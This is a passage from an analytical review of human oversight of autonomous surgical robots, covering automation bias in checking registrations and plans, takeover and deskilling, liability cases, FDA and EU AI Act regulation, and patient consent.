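Cardiac surgeons showed a similar weakness when they judged written reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated the answers of five language models to 15 complex cases. The surgeons then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, while about 90% stayed the same. Leon and colleagues conclude that the surgeons had been too ready to accept plausible but wrong reasoning. During an operation, surgeons have no expert answer to check their first judgement against.

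### Checking whether a scan lines up with an X-ray

Registration needs its own check, because registration errors don't show in the plan. In some operations, the software aligns a 3D scan with X-ray images taken with the patient on the operating table. It calculates what an X-ray of the scan would look like from the same angle and overlays this simulated X-ray on the real one. Someone then has to decide whether the two match.

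Sue Min Cho, Mathias Unberath and others at Johns Hopkins University have tested how well people judge image alignments. In the first experiment, reported in *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery* (Cho, Grupp and colleagues, 2023), 22 participants judged simulated alignments on 12 X-ray images of the pelvis. They saw the outline of the calculated image in three versions: alone, with circles around areas that might not match, and with arrows from the outline to features that might fit better.

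People did better than chance with every version. When the researchers used one fixed limit for an acceptable alignment, the arrows gave the highest accuracy, 65.1%. When they set a separate limit for each version, the circles did best, at 70.4%. Even at that accuracy, people misjudge about three alignments in ten, which is far too often if a robot will drill based on their answer.

The participants may not have taken the task seriously enough, because nothing happened if they were wrong. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feeling the Stakes*. Everyone trained on six cases in an office. Half then judged six more cases in an office, while the others did so in a mock operating room, near a draped model of a patient and a robot arm carrying a surgical wire. If someone in the second group accepted an alignment, the arm moved as if to insert the wire. The researchers excluded three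 of the 21 volunteers because their answers about the setting didn't match the room they had been in.

| | Office (9 people) | Mock operating room (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 70% | 73% |
| Average clicks | 5.45 | 11.02 |
| "My decision has an impact" (out of 5) | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| Rise in workload score since training | 7.59 | 16.57 |

The people in the mock operating room clicked about twice as much, felt that more depended on their decisions, and found the work more demanding. Participants reported about the same confidence in both rooms. Those in the mock operating room were no more accurate, though the experiment was too small to be sure. This is discouraging if we hope that surgeons will catch more errors when operating on a real patient. Participants seem to have tried harder without having enough information in the images to do the task well.

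In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath (2024) used an eye tracker to record where participants looked as they judged alignments. The software divided each image into squares and gave more weight to those where the X-ray and the scan matched badly. Participants who looked at these areas more often and for longer made smaller errors. How widely their gaze wandered made no significant difference. However, the tracker failed for 12 of the 22 participants, so the result depends on ten people. It could also mean only that people who are good at the task know where to look.

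Software could use this to warn that someone has approved an alignment without looking at the doubtful areas, but only if it has already located those areas, in which case it could simply point them out. The circles in the 2023 experiment did roughly that, and accuracy still reached only about 70%.

### A second opinion from software

People might judge alignments better with a neural network's help. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) trained a network to accept alignments that were off by less than 2 mm on average and reject the rest. They showed its results to five people with engineering backgrounds. In one condition, participants also saw explanations, which included a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the result and a separate indicator of whether the result was certain.

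| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 54.7% |
| Participants with the network's verdict | 71% |
| Participants with the verdict and explanations | 68.1% |
| The network alone | 76% |

The network's verdict helped participants, but they would have done better still by always agreeing with it. They often failed to override the network when it was wrong. The explanations made them trust the network more and helped a little with some of its errors, but didn't raise overall accuracy.

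Each participant judged 12 cases per condition, and the researchers chose the cases so that the network was wrong in half of them. To calculate these percentages, they weighted the answers to match how often the network was wrong in the full set of images. With five participants, each of the four kinds of case produced only 15 answers per condition, so the difference between 71% and 68.1% means little.

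About 72% of the alignments in the full set were bad, so someone who rejected everything without looking would have been right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than the participants with the network's help. The network was least reliable when it accepted an alignment, which is also when errors matter most, because an operator who trusted it would let the robot proceed on a bad alignment. By the researchers' figures, about 45% of the alignments it accepted were bad.

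None of this evidence comes from surgeons. The volunteers in the mock operating room were about 24 years old on average, and surgeons who read X-rays every week may do better. But Cho and colleagues expect hospitals to give some of this checking to technicians or specialists, so testing engineers is not unreasonable. Surgeons also don't have to rely on the image alone when there is a bony landmark they can touch with a probe.

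### Why it isn't enough to count changed plans

Hospitals could estimate how carefully surgeons review proposed plans by recording how often surgeons change them. Planning software for knee, spine and brain-electrode surgery can log these changes automatically, but their frequency is very hard to interpret.

Let *b* be the share of plans that are bad, *h* the share of bad plans that the surgeon changes, and *f* the share of good plans that the surgeon changes. The change rate is then

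*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*

The log records only the total number of plans changed, not how many of them were bad. Suppose that 5% of plans are bad. A surgeon who rejected plans at the rates that Morais and colleagues found would change about 24% of all plans but still let 61% of the bad ones through. A surgeon who caught 90% of the bad plans and changed only 2% of the good ones would change about 6% of all plans, so a higher change rate does not necessarily mean better checking.

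A high change rate also doesn't show that the software is bad. Surgeons may move an implant by a millimetre out of habit, or because they prefer a different alignment. The same ambiguity affects the TSolution One trial, in which surgeons often implanted a shinbone part of a different size from the planned one. If the software learns a surgeon's preferences, the change rate will fall even if it makes as many real errors as before. The rate could also fall because surgeons have stopped checking the plans.

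A change rate is much more useful if somebody judges whether the changes are improvements. *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* assessed such changes for software that highlights landmarks in gallbladder surgery. The display changed 27% of the surgeons' judgements, and 70% of those changes were safer. So about 19% of all judgements became safer and 8% changed without becoming safer. This lets a hospital weigh benefits against drawbacks. For robot plans, independent surgeons could grade the original and changed plans without knowing which was which.

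Such grading misses the bad plans that nobody changed. To find those, a hospital would also have to grade a sample of accepted plans, or put faulty plans into a simulator and see which surgeons notice.

### Noticing a problem while the robot is moving

To take over after accepting a plan, the surgeon has to see the problem, decide that it is serious, stop the robot, and then correct the problem. The robot keeps moving until the surgeon stops it, so if the tool moves at speed *v* and the surgeon needs time *t* to stop it, the tool travels a distance *vt*. If the surgeon needs 1.5 seconds, the tool goes 15 mm too far at 10 mm per second and 1.5 mm too far at 1 mm per second.

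Slowing the robot down is therefore a simple way to make takeovers more effective, though it makes the operation longer. Some movements, such as the firing of STAR's needle, are too fast for anyone to see a mistake and react. Approving each firing beforehand, as the operator did in the pig operations, makes more sense than relying on a takeover.

To notice a bad proposal, the surgeon also has to be paying attention. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, students recovered worse from failures when the computer had been doing the work for them. Researchers have mostly not measured how large this effect is with surgical robots. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. About 70% of the studies concerned robots that move the camera, and the others included robots that hold tissue, help with stitches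 or remove blood. None of the studies took place in patients; about 62% used phantoms, and the rest used simulations or tissue outside the body.

The studies generally found lower workload and shorter operating times. Participants finished about 25% faster with one robot that changed the camera view according to the phase of the task. In another study, a robot that sucked away blood by itself significantly lowered the surgeon's workload. But Colan and colleagues' summary of the 19 systems that work alongside a teleoperating surgeon does not list, for any study, how long people took to notice and correct a robot's error. Colan and colleagues also excluded 41 of the 96 papers they read in full because those papers reported nothing about human factors.

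Lower workload usually helps, because a surgeon who doesn't have to hold a camera has more attention for the patient. But it could also leave a supervising surgeon with so little to do that their attention drifts, and a low workload score alone doesn't show which has happened. In *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, for example, surgeons who used AI overlays in 15 live stomach operations reported a workload of about 27 out of 100, and none found the overlays distracting. According to the study, occasional wrong labels did no harm because surgeons kept making their own visual assessment. This is encouraging, but nobody tested the surgeons with deliberate errors. The overlays also didn't control anything, so a surgeon could ignore a wrong one without having to stop a machine.

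*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* tested whether surgeons notice injuries in videos of operations where a real injury had occurred. Researchers randomly assigned surgeons to watch with or without an AI overlay, and the surgeons recorded when they thought they saw an injury. For one video, recognition was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher, so the overlay could have raised recognition a lot or lowered it slightly.

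Surgeons with a certificate in endoscopic skill recognised the injury 84.6% of the time with the ordinary video and 70.4% of the time with the overlay. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers call the idea that overlays distract experienced surgeons speculative. Even with the ordinary video, certified surgeons missed the injury about one time in seven, although they had been asked to record injuries and had nothing to do except watch. Someone supervising a robot watches in much the same way, and for much longer.

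### Robots that ask for help

A robot could make takeovers easier by warning the surgeon in advance. In confidence-based control, the software estimates how likely its next action is to succeed and hands over some or all control if the estimate is too low. In their review of human oversight, Cho and colleagues describe a 2018 version of STAR that shifted control between robot and operator in this way. The operator spent less time working than with purely manual control. The same group later used the method to close the top of the vagina.

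Having the robot ask for help solves part of the problem of attention. If it asks for help with five stitches out of 30, the surgeon can look closely at those five. This also avoids a sudden emergency, because the surgeon takes control before the needle moves.

The robot may be confident and wrong. For example, the alignment checker from the 2025 experiment indicated its certainty using conformal prediction, with sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The network counted as certain if the set contained only "accept" or only "reject", and as uncertain if it contained both.

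A set with both answers always includes the right one, so misses occur only when the network seems certain. Suppose it is uncertain about half of the alignments. The sets can miss the right answer in up to 10% of all cases, and because these misses all fall in the other half, up to one in five of the "certain" verdicts is wrong. The 90% guarantee holds across all alignments, but an operator who takes it to mean that "certain" verdicts are wrong one time in ten would trust them too much. An operator who checked only the uncertain cases would miss every one of these errors.

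A robot can also ask for help too often. If its threshold is very cautious, it will stop for many actions that would have succeeded, and surgeons may start to dismiss its requests. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and should be much higher for placing a clip on an artery than for moving the camera.

In other designs, the surgeon and robot share control continuously. Cho and colleagues describe an experimental system for drilling screw holes in the spine that shows the planned path in augmented reality, lets the surgeon feel forces through the controls, and continually estimates where the surgeon is looking. The system did better than either the surgeon or the robot alone. A surgeon who is still holding the tool can hardly lose track of the operation, which also supports the Mako's arrangement. But shared control gives up most of the labour savings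 expected from an autonomous robot.

The same review describes software for brain surgery that produces a single risk map from two sources of uncertainty, the boundaries of structures on the scan and how far the brain may have shifted. A planner can then keep further away from a vessel whose position is uncertain. This leaves the surgeon less to notice, so it may be more useful than a warning. Like any estimate of uncertainty, the map covers only the kinds of error its designers thought to include.

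### Keeping the skill to take over

A surgeon who takes over must also be able to do the operation. This is harder to guarantee when robots work well, because surgeons practise less by hand. In the TSolution One trial, surgeons had to do some or all of the robot's work themselves in about 7% of operations. At that rate, a surgeon who did 50 robotic knee replacements a year would do three or four unplanned manual procedures, most of them starting partway through. A surgeon in training might never do enough of them to become good at them.

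The best-known evidence that clinicians can lose skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 1,443 examinations that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

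The doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to beginners who had never learned the skill. But the study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so changes in the patients or the pace of work could explain some or all of the drop. The study also measured how well doctors spot things in a video, and a surgeon's manual skill might fade more slowly or more quickly. The result is more directly relevant to surgeons who supervise, because supervision mostly involves spotting things.

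Writers on surgery expect a similar effect but have little data of their own. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that trainees are at most risk, and that long reliance on recommendations may also make experienced surgeons less vigilant. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* distinguishes software that supports a trainee's reasoning, which may do no harm, from step-by-step prompting, which can get a trainee through an operation without teaching them the anatomy or what to do when something fails. It proposes testing whether performance lasts when the guidance is removed.

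For robots that propose plans, this test would have two parts. In the first, the surgeon would plan a case without seeing the robot's suggestions. In the second, the surgeon would finish by hand an operation the robot had begun. Ordinary practice in manual surgery would prepare a surgeon for most of this, but not for taking over when the robot has milled only part of a bone.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

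The most common proposal is to teach doctors about AI and its mistakes. AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare technology, describes an experiment with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The newsletter concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. This is fair if "prevent" means "remove", but all the physicians had the training, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced the bias.

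The table lists this and other remedies by how far researchers have tested them.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Circles or arrows that mark possible misalignment | Tested on 22 people; best accuracy was 65–70% |
| A second opinion from software | Tested on five engineers; better than people alone, worse than the software alone |
| Explanations of the software's verdict | Tested on the same five; more trust but no gain in accuracy |
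| Training in how AI fails | Tested on 44 physicians, without an untrained group |
| Control that depends on the robot's confidence | Tested with STAR; saved the operator time |
| Maps of where registration is reliable | Tested in simulated tumour removal |
| Warnings based on where the surgeon looks | Not tested; gaze went with accuracy in ten people |
| A preview of the robot's movements in a virtual copy of the patient | Proposed |
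| Reminders that the human is accountable | Proposed |

*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* warns that a confident but wrong overlay may fix a false picture of the anatomy in the surgeon's mind. It recommends that the screen show which structures are visible to the software and which are only inferred, and avoid any wording that seems to give permission to cut. The surgeon should also be able to hide the overlay, look at the plain video and record a disagreement. The review favours a short prompt at the moment of decision over constant colouring of the whole picture, which can clutter the view.

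These suggestions are easy to implement and seem sensible, particularly the distinction between seen and inferred structures. A needle planner could make the same distinction for a vessel it had traced only partly on the scan. Showing numbers with less precision might also help, since a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. But explanations also seemed sensible before anyone tested them, and they made people more trusting without making them more accurate. A change to the screen should therefore be judged by whether it leads surgeons to reject more bad plans, not only by whether they prefer it.

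Reminders of accountability seem less promising. The people in the mock operating room already felt that more depended on their decisions, and they clicked twice as often, but their accuracy hardly changed. A reminder may help a surgeon who has stopped looking, but it can't do much for one who looks carefully at an image and still can't see that the alignment is 3 mm off.

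## Who answers for a plan the surgeon accepted

Suppose a spine robot has the 3 mm registration error described earlier, so both screw paths it offers look safe but lead into the spinal canal. The surgeon picks one, the drill injures a nerve, and the patient sues. No court appears to have decided a case in which a surgeon chose between a robot's plans. Judges would probably start from the ordinary rules, which treat the duties of the surgeon, the manufacturer and the hospital separately.

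### What each of them owed the patient

A patient who sues for negligence must show that someone who owed them a duty of care was less careful than a reasonable person in the same position, and that this caused the harm. The argument that the surgeon chose the wrong path is weak, because the other path would also have entered the canal. A stronger argument is that the surgeon drilled without checking the registration. The patient has a good case if the manual told surgeons to touch a separate landmark first and this surgeon skipped that step. If the surgeon did the check and the probe appeared in the right place, the case is poor, because a reasonable surgeon would also have gone ahead.

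Product liability concerns the robot rather than the surgeon's conduct. The patient could argue that the design was unsafe because the software let the drill start without an independent check of the registration. The patient could also argue that the warnings were inadequate because they didn't state that the clearances on the screen look the same when the registration is wrong. The manufacturer would probably reply that the surgeon's approval of the path was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that breaks the link between a fault and the harm. That reply seems weak if the surgeon had no way to see the fault, but much stronger if the surgeon ignored a clear instruction to check for it.

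The hospital decides who may use the robot and how much training they need first. It could be negligent if it let the surgeon operate without any training in how to check a registration.

The Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) shows how these duties fit together, although the robot was a da Vinci, which doesn't propose plans. In 2008, a surgeon used one to remove Fred Taylor's prostate, in the surgeon's first unsupervised operation with the robot. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt them steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39, he had already had three operations on his lower abdomen, and because of his weight the surgeon did not tilt him steeply. Taylor suffered a torn rectum. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications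 had hastened his death.

The surgeon and the hospital settled before the trial, and the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a manufacturer can warn the doctor instead of the patient. The court held that warning the doctor does not replace warning the hospital, which needs to know the risks to decide who may operate. This hospital had required two supervised operations. Other hospitals in the state required three or four, and experts testified that surgeons become confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations.

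By the same reasoning, the maker of the spine robot would have to warn the hospital about registration errors, even if it had already warned the surgeon. The hospital could then require a landmark check. But the decision binds only Washington's courts, and it relies on a state law that requires warnings to come "with the product". The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the case an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow. According to the firm, the court also applied strict liability to the missing hospital warning, so the patient would not have to prove that the maker was careless.

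### Proving what went wrong

A dispute in Texas is closer to the spine example because it concerns the position software displayed for a surgeon's instruments. The device, TruDi, is a navigation system for sinus surgery, not a robot. It can use machine learning, which its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021, to calculate a path between two points the surgeon picks. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes lawsuits by two patients who had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023. Both allege that the AI contributed to an injury to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Both suits were ongoing when Reuters reported on them.

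In the roughly three years before TruDi had AI, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since AI was added, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. Nobody has confirmed these reports, and without the number of operations they don't show that AI made the system more dangerous. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that one version of the software displayed the tip of a scraping tool in the wrong place. The FDA gives the cause as a change in software design and does not mention AI. The two patients had balloon procedures, so the recall neither confirms nor refutes their claims.

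Patients may struggle even to find out whom to sue. Manatt's *AI Litigation Update* describes a patient who petitioned a Texas court in 2023 for evidence before filing a lawsuit, including evidence from her surgeon and the maker of another device used in the operation. In the spine case, the patient would need the robot's registration log, which the hospital or the manufacturer would hold.

In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive on defective products meant to make such claims easier to prove. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

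### How US regulation relies on the surgeon

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and puts surgical robots in Class II, for moderate risk. Lee and colleagues trace this to 1993, when the FDA cleared AESOP, a robot that positioned the camera in keyhole surgery, through the 510(k) process. Under 510(k), the manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Of the 49 robots Lee and colleagues reviewed, 44 came through 510(k), including all three at Level 3. The other five used the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses the risk of a device that has no predicate. That device can then serve as a predicate for later ones.

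Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that a surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. This describes the da Vinci well, but not TSolution One, where the safeguard is the surgeon's review of the plan. Lee and colleagues think this review may be adequate for today's robots but not for more autonomous ones.

The manufacturer can count the surgeon's decision as a risk control before the robot goes on sale and point to it in court after an injury. Both arguments assume that surgeons can recognise a bad plan, but a manufacturer can show that its robot is equivalent to an older one without measuring how often surgeons do so.

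The surgeon may also have had a different job with the older robot. For example, a manufacturer's first model might hold a drill guide on a path the surgeon has drawn. The second drills the hole itself, the third suggests a path, and the fourth offers several and recommends one. If the manufacturer compares each model only with the one before, no single change looks large, but by the fourth model the surgeon is judging the software's paths instead of drawing one. Critics call this predicate creep. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review by surgeons and engineers, warns that manufacturers can exploit it to add significant features without the scrutiny a new device would get.

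Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that manufacturers can get AI devices through the FDA's 510(k) route by citing earlier devices that had no AI. Most AI devices don't have to be tested on patients before they go on sale. Researchers found 182 recalls involving 60 AI devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices under similar rules. The higher rate doesn't prove that the 510(k) route caused the faults, since new software may need more corrections at first.

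The 510(k) route also serves a reasonable purpose by sparing manufacturers and patients a new trial for every small improvement. It still allows trials where they are needed, such as the one for TSolution One's use in knees.

### What stricter approval would cost

The alternative is premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, which it uses for high-risk (Class III) devices. Lee and colleagues discuss it for future robots at Levels 4 and 5. The argument for it is that if the surgeon no longer checks each decision, somebody has to check the robot thoroughly beforehand, and comparing it with an older, less autonomous machine can't replace that.

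Yang and colleagues cite an industry association's survey, which found that bringing a device to market cost an average of $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. The 510(k) devices took 10 months and the others 54, but these times are not comparable because the first runs from filing to clearance and the second from the company's first contact with the FDA until the product was on the market. The survey is also old, dated 2014 in the editorial's text and 2010 in its reference list.

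Even if the true gap is smaller, it would matter most to small companies. Lee and colleagues warn that premarket approval could keep them out of the market, and that specialties with few patients could fall further behind. A slow process also makes patients less safe if it delays a robot that would have prevented injuries.

The FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, and a robot that makes medical decisions would arguably be a device that practices medicine. Yang and colleagues, who raise this problem, suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot, much as it licenses surgeons.

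FDA policy has so far changed more for AI software than for robots. In December 2024, the FDA finalised guidance on how a manufacturer can have a plan for future changes to AI software authorised along with the device. It applies to AI in medical devices generally and sets no requirements by level of autonomy. In May 2026, *Evolving surgical teams* still described 510(k) and De Novo as the routes to market for surgical robots, and a move to Class III as only a possibility.

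A robot's autonomy level would be a poor trigger for stricter approval, because on some scales a manufacturer can lower it by adding a token second plan. Regulators would do better to look at what the safety case depends on. If it depends on surgeons catching bad plans or bad registrations, the manufacturer could show surgeons some faulty ones in a simulator and report how many they catch. This would test the most important assumption in the safety case, and would probably cost far less than full premarket approval.

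### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains such an assumption. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

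For the spine robot, a choice of two paths and a stop button would cover only part of what Article 14 describes. The surgeon could refuse both paths or halt the drill, but would have trouble noticing a malfunction that didn't change the picture on the screen. A separate registration check would bring the design much closer. However, the article requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate" and sets no minimum for how many errors people must catch. A manufacturer might try to comply by putting a warning about automation bias in the manual, but knowing about the bias wouldn't reveal a 3 mm error to the surgeon.

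European device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use. The AI Act adds further duties, which manufacturers can build into their existing systems for managing risk and quality. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include medical device law. The later date therefore applies to a surgical robot if its AI is itself a medical device or a safety component of one and the robot needs an assessment by an outside body, as surgical robots generally do.

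| Date | What happens | Effect on surgical robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where device law makes AI Act duties unnecessary | Could narrow Article 14 for some robots |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III uses | None, unless a robot also has such a use |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for Annex I products | Article 14 and the other high-risk duties apply to new models |
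| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for systems intended for public authorities | May bring in older models meant for public hospitals |

The 2028 date will not apply to many robots at first. If a manufacturer has sold even one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2030 that was not designed with Article 14 in mind.

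The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to its preamble, software that only assists the user or improves performance does not have a safety function. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers health, so it covers software that picks a drill path next to the spinal canal, even if the manufacturer says the software only assists the surgeon. A planner can come under the Act without using machine learning, since the Omnibus's list of AI technologies includes systems based on "search and optimisation". Some of the planners that rank needle paths by a cost function could therefore count as AI.

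Manufacturers wanted to avoid this double regulation. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says that the industry association had asked for a single route through device law. The Omnibus gave machinery its own route but kept medical devices under the AI Act. A Commission proposal from December 2025, noted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, could still change this by making device law the main framework for medical AI. If it passes, the oversight duty for surgical robots will depend on how much of Article 14 is carried over into device law.

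Article 14 does not itself provide compensation, but under the directive on defective products, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. From August 2028, a patient injured by a new robot could therefore argue that its poor design for oversight made it defective.

### Keeping the surgeon in charge

*Evolving surgical teams* argues for leaving the decision with the surgeon. Under its proposal, AI generates several options for the next step, each with its chance of a good outcome, and the surgeon selects one, changes it if necessary and carries it out. The surgeon usually knows the most about the patient and the operation so far, while software that learned from past cases may fail in an emergency or with an unusual patient. The operating team also needs to know beforehand whether the surgeon or the software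 makes the final decision, because there is no time to discuss it if a vessel starts to bleed.

According to the review, this arrangement also "clarifies liability". It does make clear whom to sue, but that person may not deserve the blame. In the spine case, the displayed chances of success would also have been wrong, because the software would have calculated them from the same bad registration.

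The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had little power to control fails, which protects the system and its makers. A surgeon who approves a robot's plan is clearly at risk of this. In one experiment, surgeons accepted about 61% of wrong cutting lines, so a surgeon's signature on a plan is weak evidence that anyone could see it was sound. Wording can also shift the blame in advance. For instance, Zimmer Biomet's vision of future robots describes software that recommends plans and a robot that then carries out "the surgeon's plan".

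In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) apply to surgery an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners in that debate had pointed out that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is not really in control. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that for the surgeon's choice at Level 3 to be more than a formality, the surgeon must understand the reasons for each proposed strategy, be able to compare the strategies, and have time to decide. Robots may need to explain their plans to make this possible.

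They then argue that a surgeon who neglected these duties may be responsible for harm that more careful control might have prevented. A surgeon who did everything required can rebut the accusation, and responsibility may pass to other people. This rule is fairer than blaming whoever pressed "accept", but the spine case shows a gap. The surgeon could have understood and compared both paths perfectly and still have known nothing about the registration, so meaningful control also has to cover the measurements behind the plans.

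The crumple zone argument also has limits, because a surgeon, unlike a passenger, can touch a landmark, ask for a new scan or drill by hand. A surgeon who is blamed after skipping an easy check that would have revealed the error is being blamed for their own failure.

### Moving responsibility to the manufacturer

As robots carry out more of an operation by themselves, holding the manufacturer responsible becomes more natural. The manufacturer designed the planner, chose the safety limits and can collect data from every hospital that uses the robot. If a registration error occurs once in 500 operations, a single surgeon may never see one, but the manufacturer can find the pattern and correct the software everywhere. It can also spread the cost of compensation across all its sales. Liability would give it a reason to build the independent check into the next version, whereas holding the surgeon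 liable encourages one person to be careful.

The surgeon's role is smallest in a design that Ficuciello and colleagues consider for emergencies. They ask whether a robot should sometimes act without approval, because if an aneurysm bursts, it might stop the bleeding faster than a surgeon could read a plan. If the robot acted without approval, the surgeon would not have accepted the plan, and the manufacturer would have to answer for much more of the result.

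But registration depends partly on people in the operating room. A manufacturer can't prevent a surgeon from touching the wrong point, or know that a nurse has bumped the tracker. If it had to pay for every bad outcome, it might refuse to sell the robot for difficult patients, and surgeons might check less carefully. The manufacturer also isn't responsible for every earlier mistake just because the robot cuts autonomously. If the robot mills exactly where the surgeon mistakenly placed the implant in the plan, the surgeon made the error, however little they did during the cutting.

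It seems best to divide responsibility according to who could reasonably have prevented the error. In the spine case, the manufacturer should answer if the software accepted a poor match or offered no independent check. The surgeon should answer for skipping an available check, and the hospital for letting a surgeon operate who had never learned to do it. More than one of them may be at fault. Dividing responsibility this way takes more work than blaming the person who chose the plan, and it requires the robot to record the registration, the plans it showed, any warnings and the surgeon's response.

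### What patients should be told

A patient can consent to how the surgeon and the robot will divide the work, but not to a particular drill path if the robot will work it out during the operation. Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, discuss an invented patient who worries that a machine will perform parts of her surgery. They argue that the surgeon should explain when the automated parts take place and what the surgeon does meanwhile. The surgeon should also describe what is known, what is still unknown, and the alternatives, including the same operation without AI.

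They add that the surgeon must admit not knowing exactly how a machine-learning system reaches its decisions. That is honest, but patients probably care more about how often the system is wrong and what happens when it is. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest telling patients how the surgeon can override the robot and how its results compare with conventional surgery. If the surgeon can't answer a technical question, an engineer could help.

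In a 2006 case about a hip replacement with ROBODOC, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a doctor who uses a new method must tell the patient that it may carry unknown risks. The patient still lost, because her injury was nerve damage, a risk her doctors had told her about.

Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, says patients need to know who or what is performing the operation and who is accountable if something goes wrong. But a surgeon can't promise a clear answer about accountability while the law is untested. Patients could also easily get the wrong impression of the technology. Jacobs writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues found no robot above Level 3 among those the FDA had cleared.

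For the spine operation, the surgeon could say something like, "The software will suggest where the screw should go, and I will choose the path. The robot will then drill while I watch. The main risk is that the robot has the wrong position for your spine, so I will check that first. If anything looks wrong, I will stop the robot and finish by hand." The surgeon should also say how many of these operations they have done with the robot and without it. The Taylor case suggests that this matters to patients, and any payments from the manufacturer might matter to them too. Reuters found that the surgeon in both TruDi operations had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent over about ten years.

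Patients should also be able to refuse the robot. Chappell and Teven argue that even if the robot gives better results, a patient who understands this and still prefers conventional surgery should get it, from another surgeon if necessary. *Evolving surgical teams* recommends asking separately for consent to use the patient's data for research or for training software, so that patients can accept the robot without agreeing to these uses. The consent conversation is also the time to settle any choice that depends on the patient's values, such as how to align a knee.

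A signed consent form does not excuse carelessness by the surgeon or the manufacturer. A patient who accepts that a screw may be misplaced has not agreed to let the surgeon skip the registration check, or to let the manufacturer leave it out.
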